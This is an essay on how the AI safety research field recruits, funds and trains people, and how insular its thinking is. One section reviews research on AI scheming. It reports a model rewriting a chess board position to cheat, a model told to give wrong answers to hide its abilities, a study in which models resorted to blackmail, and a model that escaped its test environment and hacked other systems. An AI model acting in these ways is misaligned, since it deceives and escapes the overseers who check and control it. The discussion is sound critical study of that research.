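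Researchers also read the same sources. Many publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. New authors can join the Alignment Forum only after winning the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment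 Research* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and recommends requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

Ahmed's interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, suggests that money also draws in outsiders. Some computer science professors took grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund to free themselves from teaching, without looking into the beliefs behind the money. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, objected that such funding pulls scientists into one ideology. But professors who take the money and keep their own research questions would make the field more varied.

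Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture but do not measure how far its members agree, though surveys give some idea. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, complain that people in alignment are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) partly confirms this with further results from AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, 84% were men, about 55% leaned progressive and only four called themselves conservative. But AE Studio recruited through LessWrong, so it would have missed people who don't read the forum.

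Opinions in AI safety vary more than backgrounds do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that the 17 experts interviewed were more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. The interviewer had asked them not to defer to other people's views. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people at an invitation-only summit in February 2026 gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100.

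They agreed much more about timing. Half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for when artificial general intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. A reader contrasted this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which half of the equivalent dates for full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The questions differed, and AI advanced greatly between the two surveys, so the narrower range may reflect better evidence as much as conformity.

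A critic of the summit survey thought the organisers had invited people from a single cluster of opinion, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers had also given attendees a reading list that promoted concern about people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on that problem. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had pushed those readings up the list, and that many people had probably answered the survey before seeing them. Views may have narrowed somewhat under either account, since people who choose one another's reading can converge without anyone directing them.

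The field may also seem more uniform to its members than it is. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers wrongly expected their peers to predict artificial general intelligence within five years. More than 55% wanted alignment to draw on more disciplines, but they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about this. Researchers who misjudge their colleagues this way may keep quiet about doubts that many others share.

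*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, has the best data on who works with whom. In the 6,442 conference papers it analysed from 2020 to 2025, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, either safety or ethics. If the camps were of similar size and authors chose collaborators without regard to camp, the figure would be around half. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, compared with 68.2% for ethics. Safety researchers are therefore only slightly more inward-looking than their critics in ethics. The analysis leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety work appears, and it doesn't measure how varied the ideas within safety are.

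### Has closeness weakened research on scheming?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that uniform thinking may have affected research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

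Early results from teaching apes to sign were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But the researchers often lived with their animals, picked out the most impressive moments and had no measure of how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published this, funders abandoned the field.

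Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and language that assumes a model has intentions. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities from testers, but the result could equally mean that models follow instructions.

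Another study reported that models cheat at chess when they face a much stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did this, as it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves may just be bad ones.

Summerfield and colleagues partly blame the community. They argue that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who expected very powerful AI soon and sincerely worried about it, and that this made those authors likely to read too much into worrying behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but Summerfield and colleagues didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing these papers with outsiders' work on equally new subjects, which might also lack good controls.

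A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that any claim about how often models misbehave needs proper controls. The researcher thought controls mattered less when the aim was to find exceptions to a rule, because a single violation disproves the claim that a model always behaves well, and added that a well-known study in which models resorted to blackmail had stated prominently that its scenario was artificial. The researcher disagreed with the critique about language, arguing that if a model is playing a character, words for beliefs and desires are the clearest way to describe what the character does.

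Later events have strengthened the case for studying scheming. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and hacked other systems did so without researchers writing a story to provoke it. The researchers' worry was therefore reasonable, but an experiment without a control is still flawed. The exchange counts against the most pessimistic view of the community, since the critics worked on AI safety themselves and one of the main people they criticised conceded much of their case.

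### Rediscovery in interpretability

The complaint about interpretability is that newcomers ignored researchers already studying how models work internally. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) attributes this to a historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish a new approach from the usual one in image research, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a model's answer. In 2021 Olah's group turned to language models, and many others followed. Language researchers had been studying the internals of such models for years and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, but the two communities hardly engaged with each other.

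According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community often reinvents the older one's methods and repeats its debates. One example is the probe, a small program that researchers train to read information from a model's internal state. Language researchers had discovered that in a badly designed probing experiment, random numbers could seem to contain more information than a trained model. Newer methods have many of the weaknesses that critics had already identified in probes. Popular beginners' guides often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a student could easily miss the earlier research.

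*EIS V*, a 2023 essay by the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper, describes two groups working on much the same problem under different names. Since at least 2012, researchers had used "entanglement" for the way a network mixes several concepts in the same neurons. AI safety researchers later used the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Casper had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the older literature.

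One reader objected that Casper had stretched the word "reinventing" to cover loose similarities between fields, and another considered reinvention valuable in itself. Casper agreed that a new description of an old idea can be productive, but thought that in this case separate terms had caused harmful confusion and isolation. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with finding induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, and say that this work excited the older community too.

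Wider recruitment could make rediscovery more common, because beginners are the least likely to know the older work. Adding papers from before 2021 to the standard courses would be a cheaper remedy. Funders may also have contributed to the problem. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But according to the same article, Google DeepMind had just cut back some of its work in the area, so the surge did not extend to every large employer.

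### How a community can settle on the wrong method

Philosophers of science have studied how sensible people can make a collective mistake. In 1990 Philip Kitcher pointed out that if every scientist chooses the method that currently looks best, nobody will be working on an alternative that might turn out to be right. He thought ambition could help spread scientists across methods, because a scientist who succeeds with an unpopular method shares the credit with fewer rivals.

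In papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how communication affects a scientific community. Simulated scientists choose between two methods, see their contacts' results, and switch to whichever method looks better. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

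A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the usual method for some task works half the time, and three research groups each test a new one five times. In one community, the groups pool their 15 results and continue only if the new method worked at least eight times. In another, the groups don't communicate, and each continues only if the method worked in at least three of its own five tests. In a third, the groups pool their results, but one started out so optimistic that it will continue with as few as six successes in 15.

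| Community | Chance that all drop a better method (works 60% of the time) | Chance that someone continues with a worse one (works 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared results, same starting beliefs | 21% | 21% |
| No contact | 3% | 68% |
| Shared results, one optimist | 3% | 60% |

Keeping groups separate or including a stubborn optimist makes it much less likely that everyone will abandon a good idea, but it also means that someone will more often waste time on a bad one. This tradeoff is worthwhile if further tests require few resources and a good method is very valuable, provided the groups eventually share their findings.

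In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that less contact helps, as Zollman had found, only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods differ little, there are few researchers and each has little data. On easier problems, less contact mainly slows everyone down. Zollman also found that little contact does harm when researchers hold very stubborn beliefs, because they may never converge on the right answer.

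Some AI safety problems probably meet these conditions. Nobody can yet run many tests of whether an alignment method will work on systems far more capable than today's, so it would be risky for the whole field to adopt one approach early. But testing a current model for a known kind of deception gives quick results, so researchers doing that should probably share as much as they can.

The two interpretability communities wasted effort by staying apart after each had something to teach the other. But their separation also let a new approach develop before older researchers could talk its inventors out of it. If both groups reached the same finding independently, the second discovery also served as a check on the first.

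### Does variety beat ability?

Advocates of diversity often cite a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. In their simulation, each solver looked for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 random values, using its own rule for where to look next. Ten solvers chosen at random did slightly better than the ten with the best individual scores, because the best solvers used similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect.

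The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem is trivial. It assumes that wherever a group gets stuck, someone in the wider population can see an improvement, so a large enough random group will reach the best answer. It compares this group with one that amounts to many copies of a single solver. Thompson thought the simulation showed that randomness helps in a search, which mathematicians already knew, and had no bearing on diversity among people.

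Patrick Grim and colleagues later varied the simulation and found that the best solvers regain their advantage when the values are less random, so that a rule that works well in one place tends to work well elsewhere. A small share of researchers produce much of the output, which suggests that skill carries over from one problem to the next and would favour selecting for ability. The model therefore gives little reason to admit weaker researchers for variety, but a better reason for a programme with 100 places to avoid filling the last ten with people who would try exactly what the first 90 are trying.

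Variety also has drawbacks that these models leave out. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) accepts that diverse teams explore more options and are less likely to settle on an appealing but wrong answer, but it notes that people with different methods find it harder to coordinate and get along. It suggests that groups of different AI models could explore alternatives in parallel much more cheaply. If that works, a small research team could get some of the benefits of variety without recruiting anyone, though teams that all used the same few models might make the same mistakes.

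### From a wider intake to more varied ideas

Suppose that 10% of a fellowship's applicants have an unusual approach, that selectors accept these people half as often as others, and that half of those accepted adopt their mentor's approach during training. A programme with 100 places would admit about five of them, and about three would keep their approach. A publicity campaign that raised their share of applicants to 30% would raise that number to about nine. If selectors instead accepted them as often as anyone else and suitable mentors helped them develop their own ideas, ten would keep their approach without a campaign.

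These figures are invented, but AI safety does have similar filters. BlueDot, MATS and SPAR share a main funder, and references from people already in the field seem to help applicants. Fellows who defer to their mentors would narrow the range of views further.

Some of this convergence comes from learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters: one sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The people least worried about catastrophe also knew least about the main ideas in AI safety. A course that taught them those ideas would probably bring the clusters closer together. That would be good if they had disagreed out of ignorance, but harmful if the course merely taught them which opinions the field respects.

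A popular video may not add much variety, because it gives millions of people the same introduction. Viewers who apply may also resemble the people already in the field, especially if they found the video through a computer science channel. With targeted recruitment, recruiters can look for people with knowledge the field lacks. A few specialists in animal behaviour, whose training covers unconscious prompting, might have improved the early scheming experiments more than another hundred programmers. The same could be true of historians, economists or language researchers who remember the older work on probes. However, recruiters would have to know what was missing, and broad outreach may attract people whose usefulness nobody had foreseen.

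The field seems to be recruiting more widely. In response to an article in Transformer, readers said that BlueDot now advertises on LinkedIn and that the UK AI Security Institute had held a conference to involve traditional academics. The institute had also offered £15 million in grants, but could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. Academics who stay in their own departments are more likely to keep using their own methods and to keep hearing from critics than people who move to Berkeley for a fellowship. Tsimerman's institute may be a less clear case, because it will bring in mathematicians but plans to begin by teaching them the existing theories of AI safety.

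Recruiting people from different backgrounds may help too, but the evidence is limited. Berg and colleagues report that men and women in alignment gave meaningfully different answers to some basic questions, including whether the work requires an engineering background. The sample was 84% male, so the comparison includes about 20 women at most.

To benefit from recruits with different ideas, a field also has to give those ideas fair consideration. In 2020 Bas Hofstra and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. Students from groups that were under-represented in their discipline were more likely to link concepts that nobody had linked before. Other scholars were less likely to take up these students' new links, and their work was less likely to lead to an academic career than equally influential work by other students. The study measured novelty and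 uptake from the wording of theses, which is a rough guide to quality, and it did not focus on AI safety. Still, it suggests that a field can recruit people with new ideas and then fail to use their ideas or keep them in academia.

### The case for a close community

Members of the field often defend its closeness as necessary for speed. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a current model could be out of date before reviewers approve it, whereas a researcher can get detailed criticism on LessWrong within days.

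Hiring people you already trust also saves time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to check a stranger's background. People who have read the same arguments can start work without weeks of explanation. One reader of Transformer argued that every fast-moving field is an insular bubble and that interfering with this would stop progress. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date, since companies, government institutes, startups, nonprofits and universities now do safety research with very different approaches. This reader also doubted that academia would look better in a fair comparison.

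These advantages matter most for early, exploratory work and are a weaker excuse for avoiding outside criticism once a result starts to influence policy. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. A group could keep its quick internal discussions and still pay two outside specialists to look for missing controls and earlier work before it publishes. That review would take days instead of months.

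### How could anyone tell whether variety has grown?

Counting research topics would be misleading, because a fast-growing field will cover more topics even if nearly everyone works on the same one. A better measure is the effective number of approaches:

Effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each approach)

If five approaches each account for 20% of papers, the effective number of approaches is five. If one accounts for 80% and the other four for 5% each, it is only about 1.5. Researchers could calculate this every year from equal-sized samples of papers, preprints and forum posts. They would need to classify each item by its method and assumptions rather than its vocabulary, or "entanglement" and "superposition" would count as two approaches.

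Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so others could extend their network to preprints and add links to disciplines such as economics and psychology. The share of citations that go to work outside AI safety would show whether newcomers are reading more widely. The share of projects that could survive for a year if Coefficient Giving withdrew would be the most useful measure of independence from funders.

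None of these measures would show whether recruitment had caused a change. To find out, courses and fellowships could ask applicants which dangers they consider most likely and which research they would pursue, then ask again a year after the programme. Surveying rejected applicants as well would show how much of any narrowing in views comes from selection and how much from training. Comparing people who arrived through films, student groups and invitations to particular disciplines would show which route brings in different ideas, and which of those ideas people still hold after the first year.

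## How many more people can the field use?

Recruits with new ideas can use them only if someone trains and employs them. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, when only a few thousand people were doing AI safety research. If that workforce were 3,000 and grew by 40% a year, the growth rate in McAleese's estimates for 2022 to 2025, it would gain 1,200 jobs, or about one for every two fellows. Fewer fellows may compete for each job than this ratio implies, since some return to their degrees and others take several fellowships in a row. Even so, a campaign that doubled the number of trained newcomers would not by itself create jobs for them.

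### How the tightest limit has moved

For much of 2022 money was fairly easy to get, because Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was promising large grants. Nonprofits had been counting on those grants when FTX collapsed that November, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, argued that the field needed more organisations. Apollo's first hiring round had attracted enough good applicants to staff a handful of other organisations. Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one also included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based this guess on his impressions from hiring and from seeing good people rejected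 elsewhere.

Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer groups of five a six-month starter grant of $250,000 to $500,000. If one group in four survived, each surviving organisation would cost funders up to $2 million. Hobbhahn thought the failures would waste little, because most of these people could not otherwise have worked on AI safety. A reader suggested that anyone able to found an organisation would do more good as a manager in an existing one. Hobbhahn answered that existing organisations were hiring too slowly to give such people a team.

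Open Philanthropy gave a different account. Ajeya Cotra, who handled its technical safety grants, said that it wanted to spend more but had nobody else working mainly on those grants. New organisations with young founders were also harder to assess and often ran into complications. A manager at a smaller fund, however, said money was one of its two biggest constraints. In 2023, then, the field was short of both money and grantmakers.

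The second shortage has eased. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had 11 staff in 2026, a third of the organization's AI grantmakers, which implies about 33 in all. Money remained tight for some projects, as Arkose's closure in 2025 showed.

### Are founders the bottleneck?

By 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the main constraints were too few training programmes and too few people to start organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) reports that MATS applications were growing 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, while the number of researchers who ended up in safety work was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the number would grow six-fold in eight years. Kidd wanted the field to grow 10-fold to 100-fold in that time, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a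 year.

Applications can rise sharply just because a programme becomes well known, so these rates don't prove that founders are the constraint. The figures on mentors are more informative. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. This suggests that plenty of people are willing to mentor, but MATS is short of mentors whom its selection committee rates highly, and perhaps of the money and staff to support more of them. While that shortage lasts, it makes sense to be selective about fellows, because each one takes time that a good mentor could have given to someone else.

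About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, which would be roughly 40 people. Kidd says he did little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each round. MATS now has a separate track for founding and field-building.

Neel Nanda disagreed with promoting this path to beginners, because founders constantly have to make hard judgements without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they have made a bad one. He struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that people learn to found organisations by doing it, and pointed out that Nanda had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. Apollo is a difficult case for Nanda's claim, since Hobbhahn was fresh from MATS and the chief operating officer was highly experienced, though apparently not in AI safety.

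Other critics worried about what new organisations would do. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a nonprofit can continue as long as its funders approve. One critic expected organisations that wanted to grow quickly to drift towards whatever work AI companies and the largest funder liked. This drift would be hard to detect from headcounts, because they would be rising.

If Nanda is right, a shortage of founders is a reason to approach experienced researchers and managers personally. Some may hesitate to leave a secure job. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed insuring them. A funder would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone whose field-building project failed and who couldn't find another decent job. The funder would pay at most $300,000 per person, and the reader expected most people to find work within months.

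### Where trained people go

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. Kidd reported 80% for an earlier group in 2025. The newer group includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the lower figure doesn't show that prospects are getting worse. Either figure is probably too high if it depends on alumni who chose to answer a survey.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. In its internal analysis, MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research skills and 30 mentioned a stronger résumé. If the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger résumé only helps one person get a job that someone else would have had.

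Fewer than half of alumni answered the 2024 survey, so the share of all alumni working on alignment is uncertain. Among those who answered, 78% were working on alignment. The share of all alumni would be 36% if none of the others were doing so, and 90% if all of them were. If the others were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, it would be about 57%.

Richards, who summarised that survey, adds that 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave more details, 64% had accepted an offer. Some careers were hard to classify. One former fellow told MATS that they held a postdoctoral post on another subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

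Kidd estimated that 22% of all alumni were doing safety work at for-profit companies. A sceptic asked why charities short of money should train staff for some of the richest employers in the world. The answer depends on whether those companies would otherwise have hired someone as good and as concerned about safety.

Some alumni also work on making AI more capable. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone speaking for MATS put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one. If 80% work on safety, about 10% work on capabilities, far more than the single respondent in 2024. Kidd estimated that only about 2% do capabilities work at frontier AI companies, so most of the others doing such work may be at less advanced companies.

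None of these figures covers the people MATS turned away. Kidd thought many of them had no better option, since independent research would suit them less well. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times, so a rejection sometimes only delays a career. The most useful comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed. If most of those who missed found safety jobs anyway, extra fellowship places would add little, but if most left for other work, the field would be losing people it could have kept by funding more fellowships.

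### A few experts or many fellows?

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. In an interview for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he compared two ways to get more technical research done. Redwood employs a few experts, while MATS trains many people who then work elsewhere. He thought it "very unclear" which was better, but said MATS looked at least competitive and had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad to have. He also thought any rule of thumb against joining MATS early on had turned out badly wrong.

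Shlegeris's judgement is somewhat credible because he was comparing MATS with his own organisation. But he offered no measurements, and the interviewer worked for MATS's main funder. MATS counts more than 215 publications over the past four years, but its mentors might have written some of those papers without the fellows.

The two organisations also depend on each other. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a retreat for student groups, spent his MATS fellowship at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. Redwood used to run training bootcamps. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that Redwood had tried to grow fairly quickly and then decided to shrink again. He thought it had produced many talented researchers, even on the harshest view of its research.

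A rough calculation shows when an expert should train others:

Gain = fellows × years of useful work × output relative to the mentor's × share who would not otherwise have entered

Suppose a mentor spends 100 hours, a twentieth of a working year, mentoring two fellows. Each fellow then works for five years at a fifth of the mentor's output, and each has a one in four chance of being someone who would not otherwise have entered the field. The expected gain is 2 × 5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or half a year of the mentor's work, which is ten times the time spent mentoring. If research output is so unequal that a typical fellow produces only 2% as much as the mentor, the gain falls to a twentieth of a year and the mentor breaks even.

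The calculation also assumes that the fellows work on something useful. One alignment researcher objected that recruits tend to move from the right problem to an easier one that doesn't help, and accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd said this concerned two mentors and the decision had been difficult. The researcher still called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered.

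Recruiting more people can also do harm. Someone who helped run recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 said the participant whose mind they had most clearly changed left another career a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned that a mentor or adviser has little control over what a recruit does in the next ten years.

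### Will newcomers be useful for long enough?

AI progress may reduce the years of useful work in that calculation. The reader who thought half of new entrants might never catch up with AI also expected it to outperform top human experts by 2028. That reader therefore wanted field-builders to start spending less on the earliest stages of recruitment.

Others replied that recruits, including some university students and a few high school students, often do useful work within a year. They can also use AI models to learn faster. If each fellow in the example did useful work for only one year, the gain would still be twice the mentor's time, although stipends and housing would be harder to justify. But someone who needs three years of preparation would be ready only after 2028. The argument therefore counts most against outreach to schoolchildren and least against approaching people who can already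 do research. It is also much weaker for policy and communications.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best recent measurement of AI research skill, partly supports the pessimistic view. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each task to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including pay. One MATS stipend would cover about 68 of the model's attempts.

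The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the test doesn't show what a person adds when working with a model. To find that out, researchers would have to compare Opus 5.5 alone with newcomers who use it. If the newcomers did no better, the field would have little use for them on this kind of task.

TasteVal also gave every participant a problem and, in the main test, a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though that was too few tasks to be sure of the drop. The strongest experts repeated experiments to check that an improvement wasn't luck, which another leading model rarely did. Neither the models' solutions nor the experts' contained a wholly new idea.

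Choosing which safety problem to study is a different skill, and models seem worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had judged better. The best model was right 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points, while other researchers agreed with the verdicts an estimated 77% of the time. The test somewhat favours people, because it kept only pairs on which the human judges had a strong preference. Before discussing the proposals with one another, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

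This result is only partly reassuring for newcomers, because the 77% describes experienced researchers. If an experienced researcher can direct dozens of projects carried out by AI agents, finding another becomes more valuable, and hiring an assistant to write code becomes less valuable. Kidd expects AI to replace or supplement what he calls "Iterators", people who are good at running one experiment after another. He thinks demand will rise for people who manage others, and perhaps for those with new theoretical ideas that AI agents can test. MATS already assesses applicants to its empirical track on research taste as well as technical skill.

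### The expected money from Anthropic

Money may soon limit the field much less. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, or about 28 times what Coefficient Giving has given since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees are likely to give too.

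Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, because the donors also care about global health, animal welfare and politics. The table assumes they spend the founders' pledge evenly over ten years and that a job costs $300,000 a year, the top of the range Hobbhahn suggested for one person's salary, computing and office.

| Share of the founders' pledge spent on AI safety | Money per year | Jobs |
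|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $11 million | 37 |
| 1% | $112 million | 373 |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | 3,733 |

Even 1% would pay for a third as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. At 10%, the field would probably run out of supervisors before it ran out of money. The 3,733 new staff would need more than 900 supervisors if each supervisor could manage four people, and McAleese counted only about 600 people in technical work.

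The money may also come slowly. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Some money is already committed. Weinberg describes a non-cash expense for charity in the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

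Some organisations won't benefit directly. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, to protect its impartiality. According to Transformer, groups that oppose the companies, such as PauseAI and MIRI, are unlikely to receive much. The new jobs may therefore be concentrated in organisations Anthropic's staff already know and like, and a recruit whose views don't suit those employers could still struggle to find work.

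If the money does arrive, wider recruitment will become more valuable. An additional qualified applicant would then add a whole person's work by filling a post that would otherwise stay empty, whereas when jobs are scarce they mostly take a place that someone almost as good would have filled. Employers could also afford to screen more people properly. But a newcomer who takes a course in January 2027 will not be ready to supervise anyone that spring, so the first employers to receive large donations will need managers and senior researchers who already have experience elsewhere.
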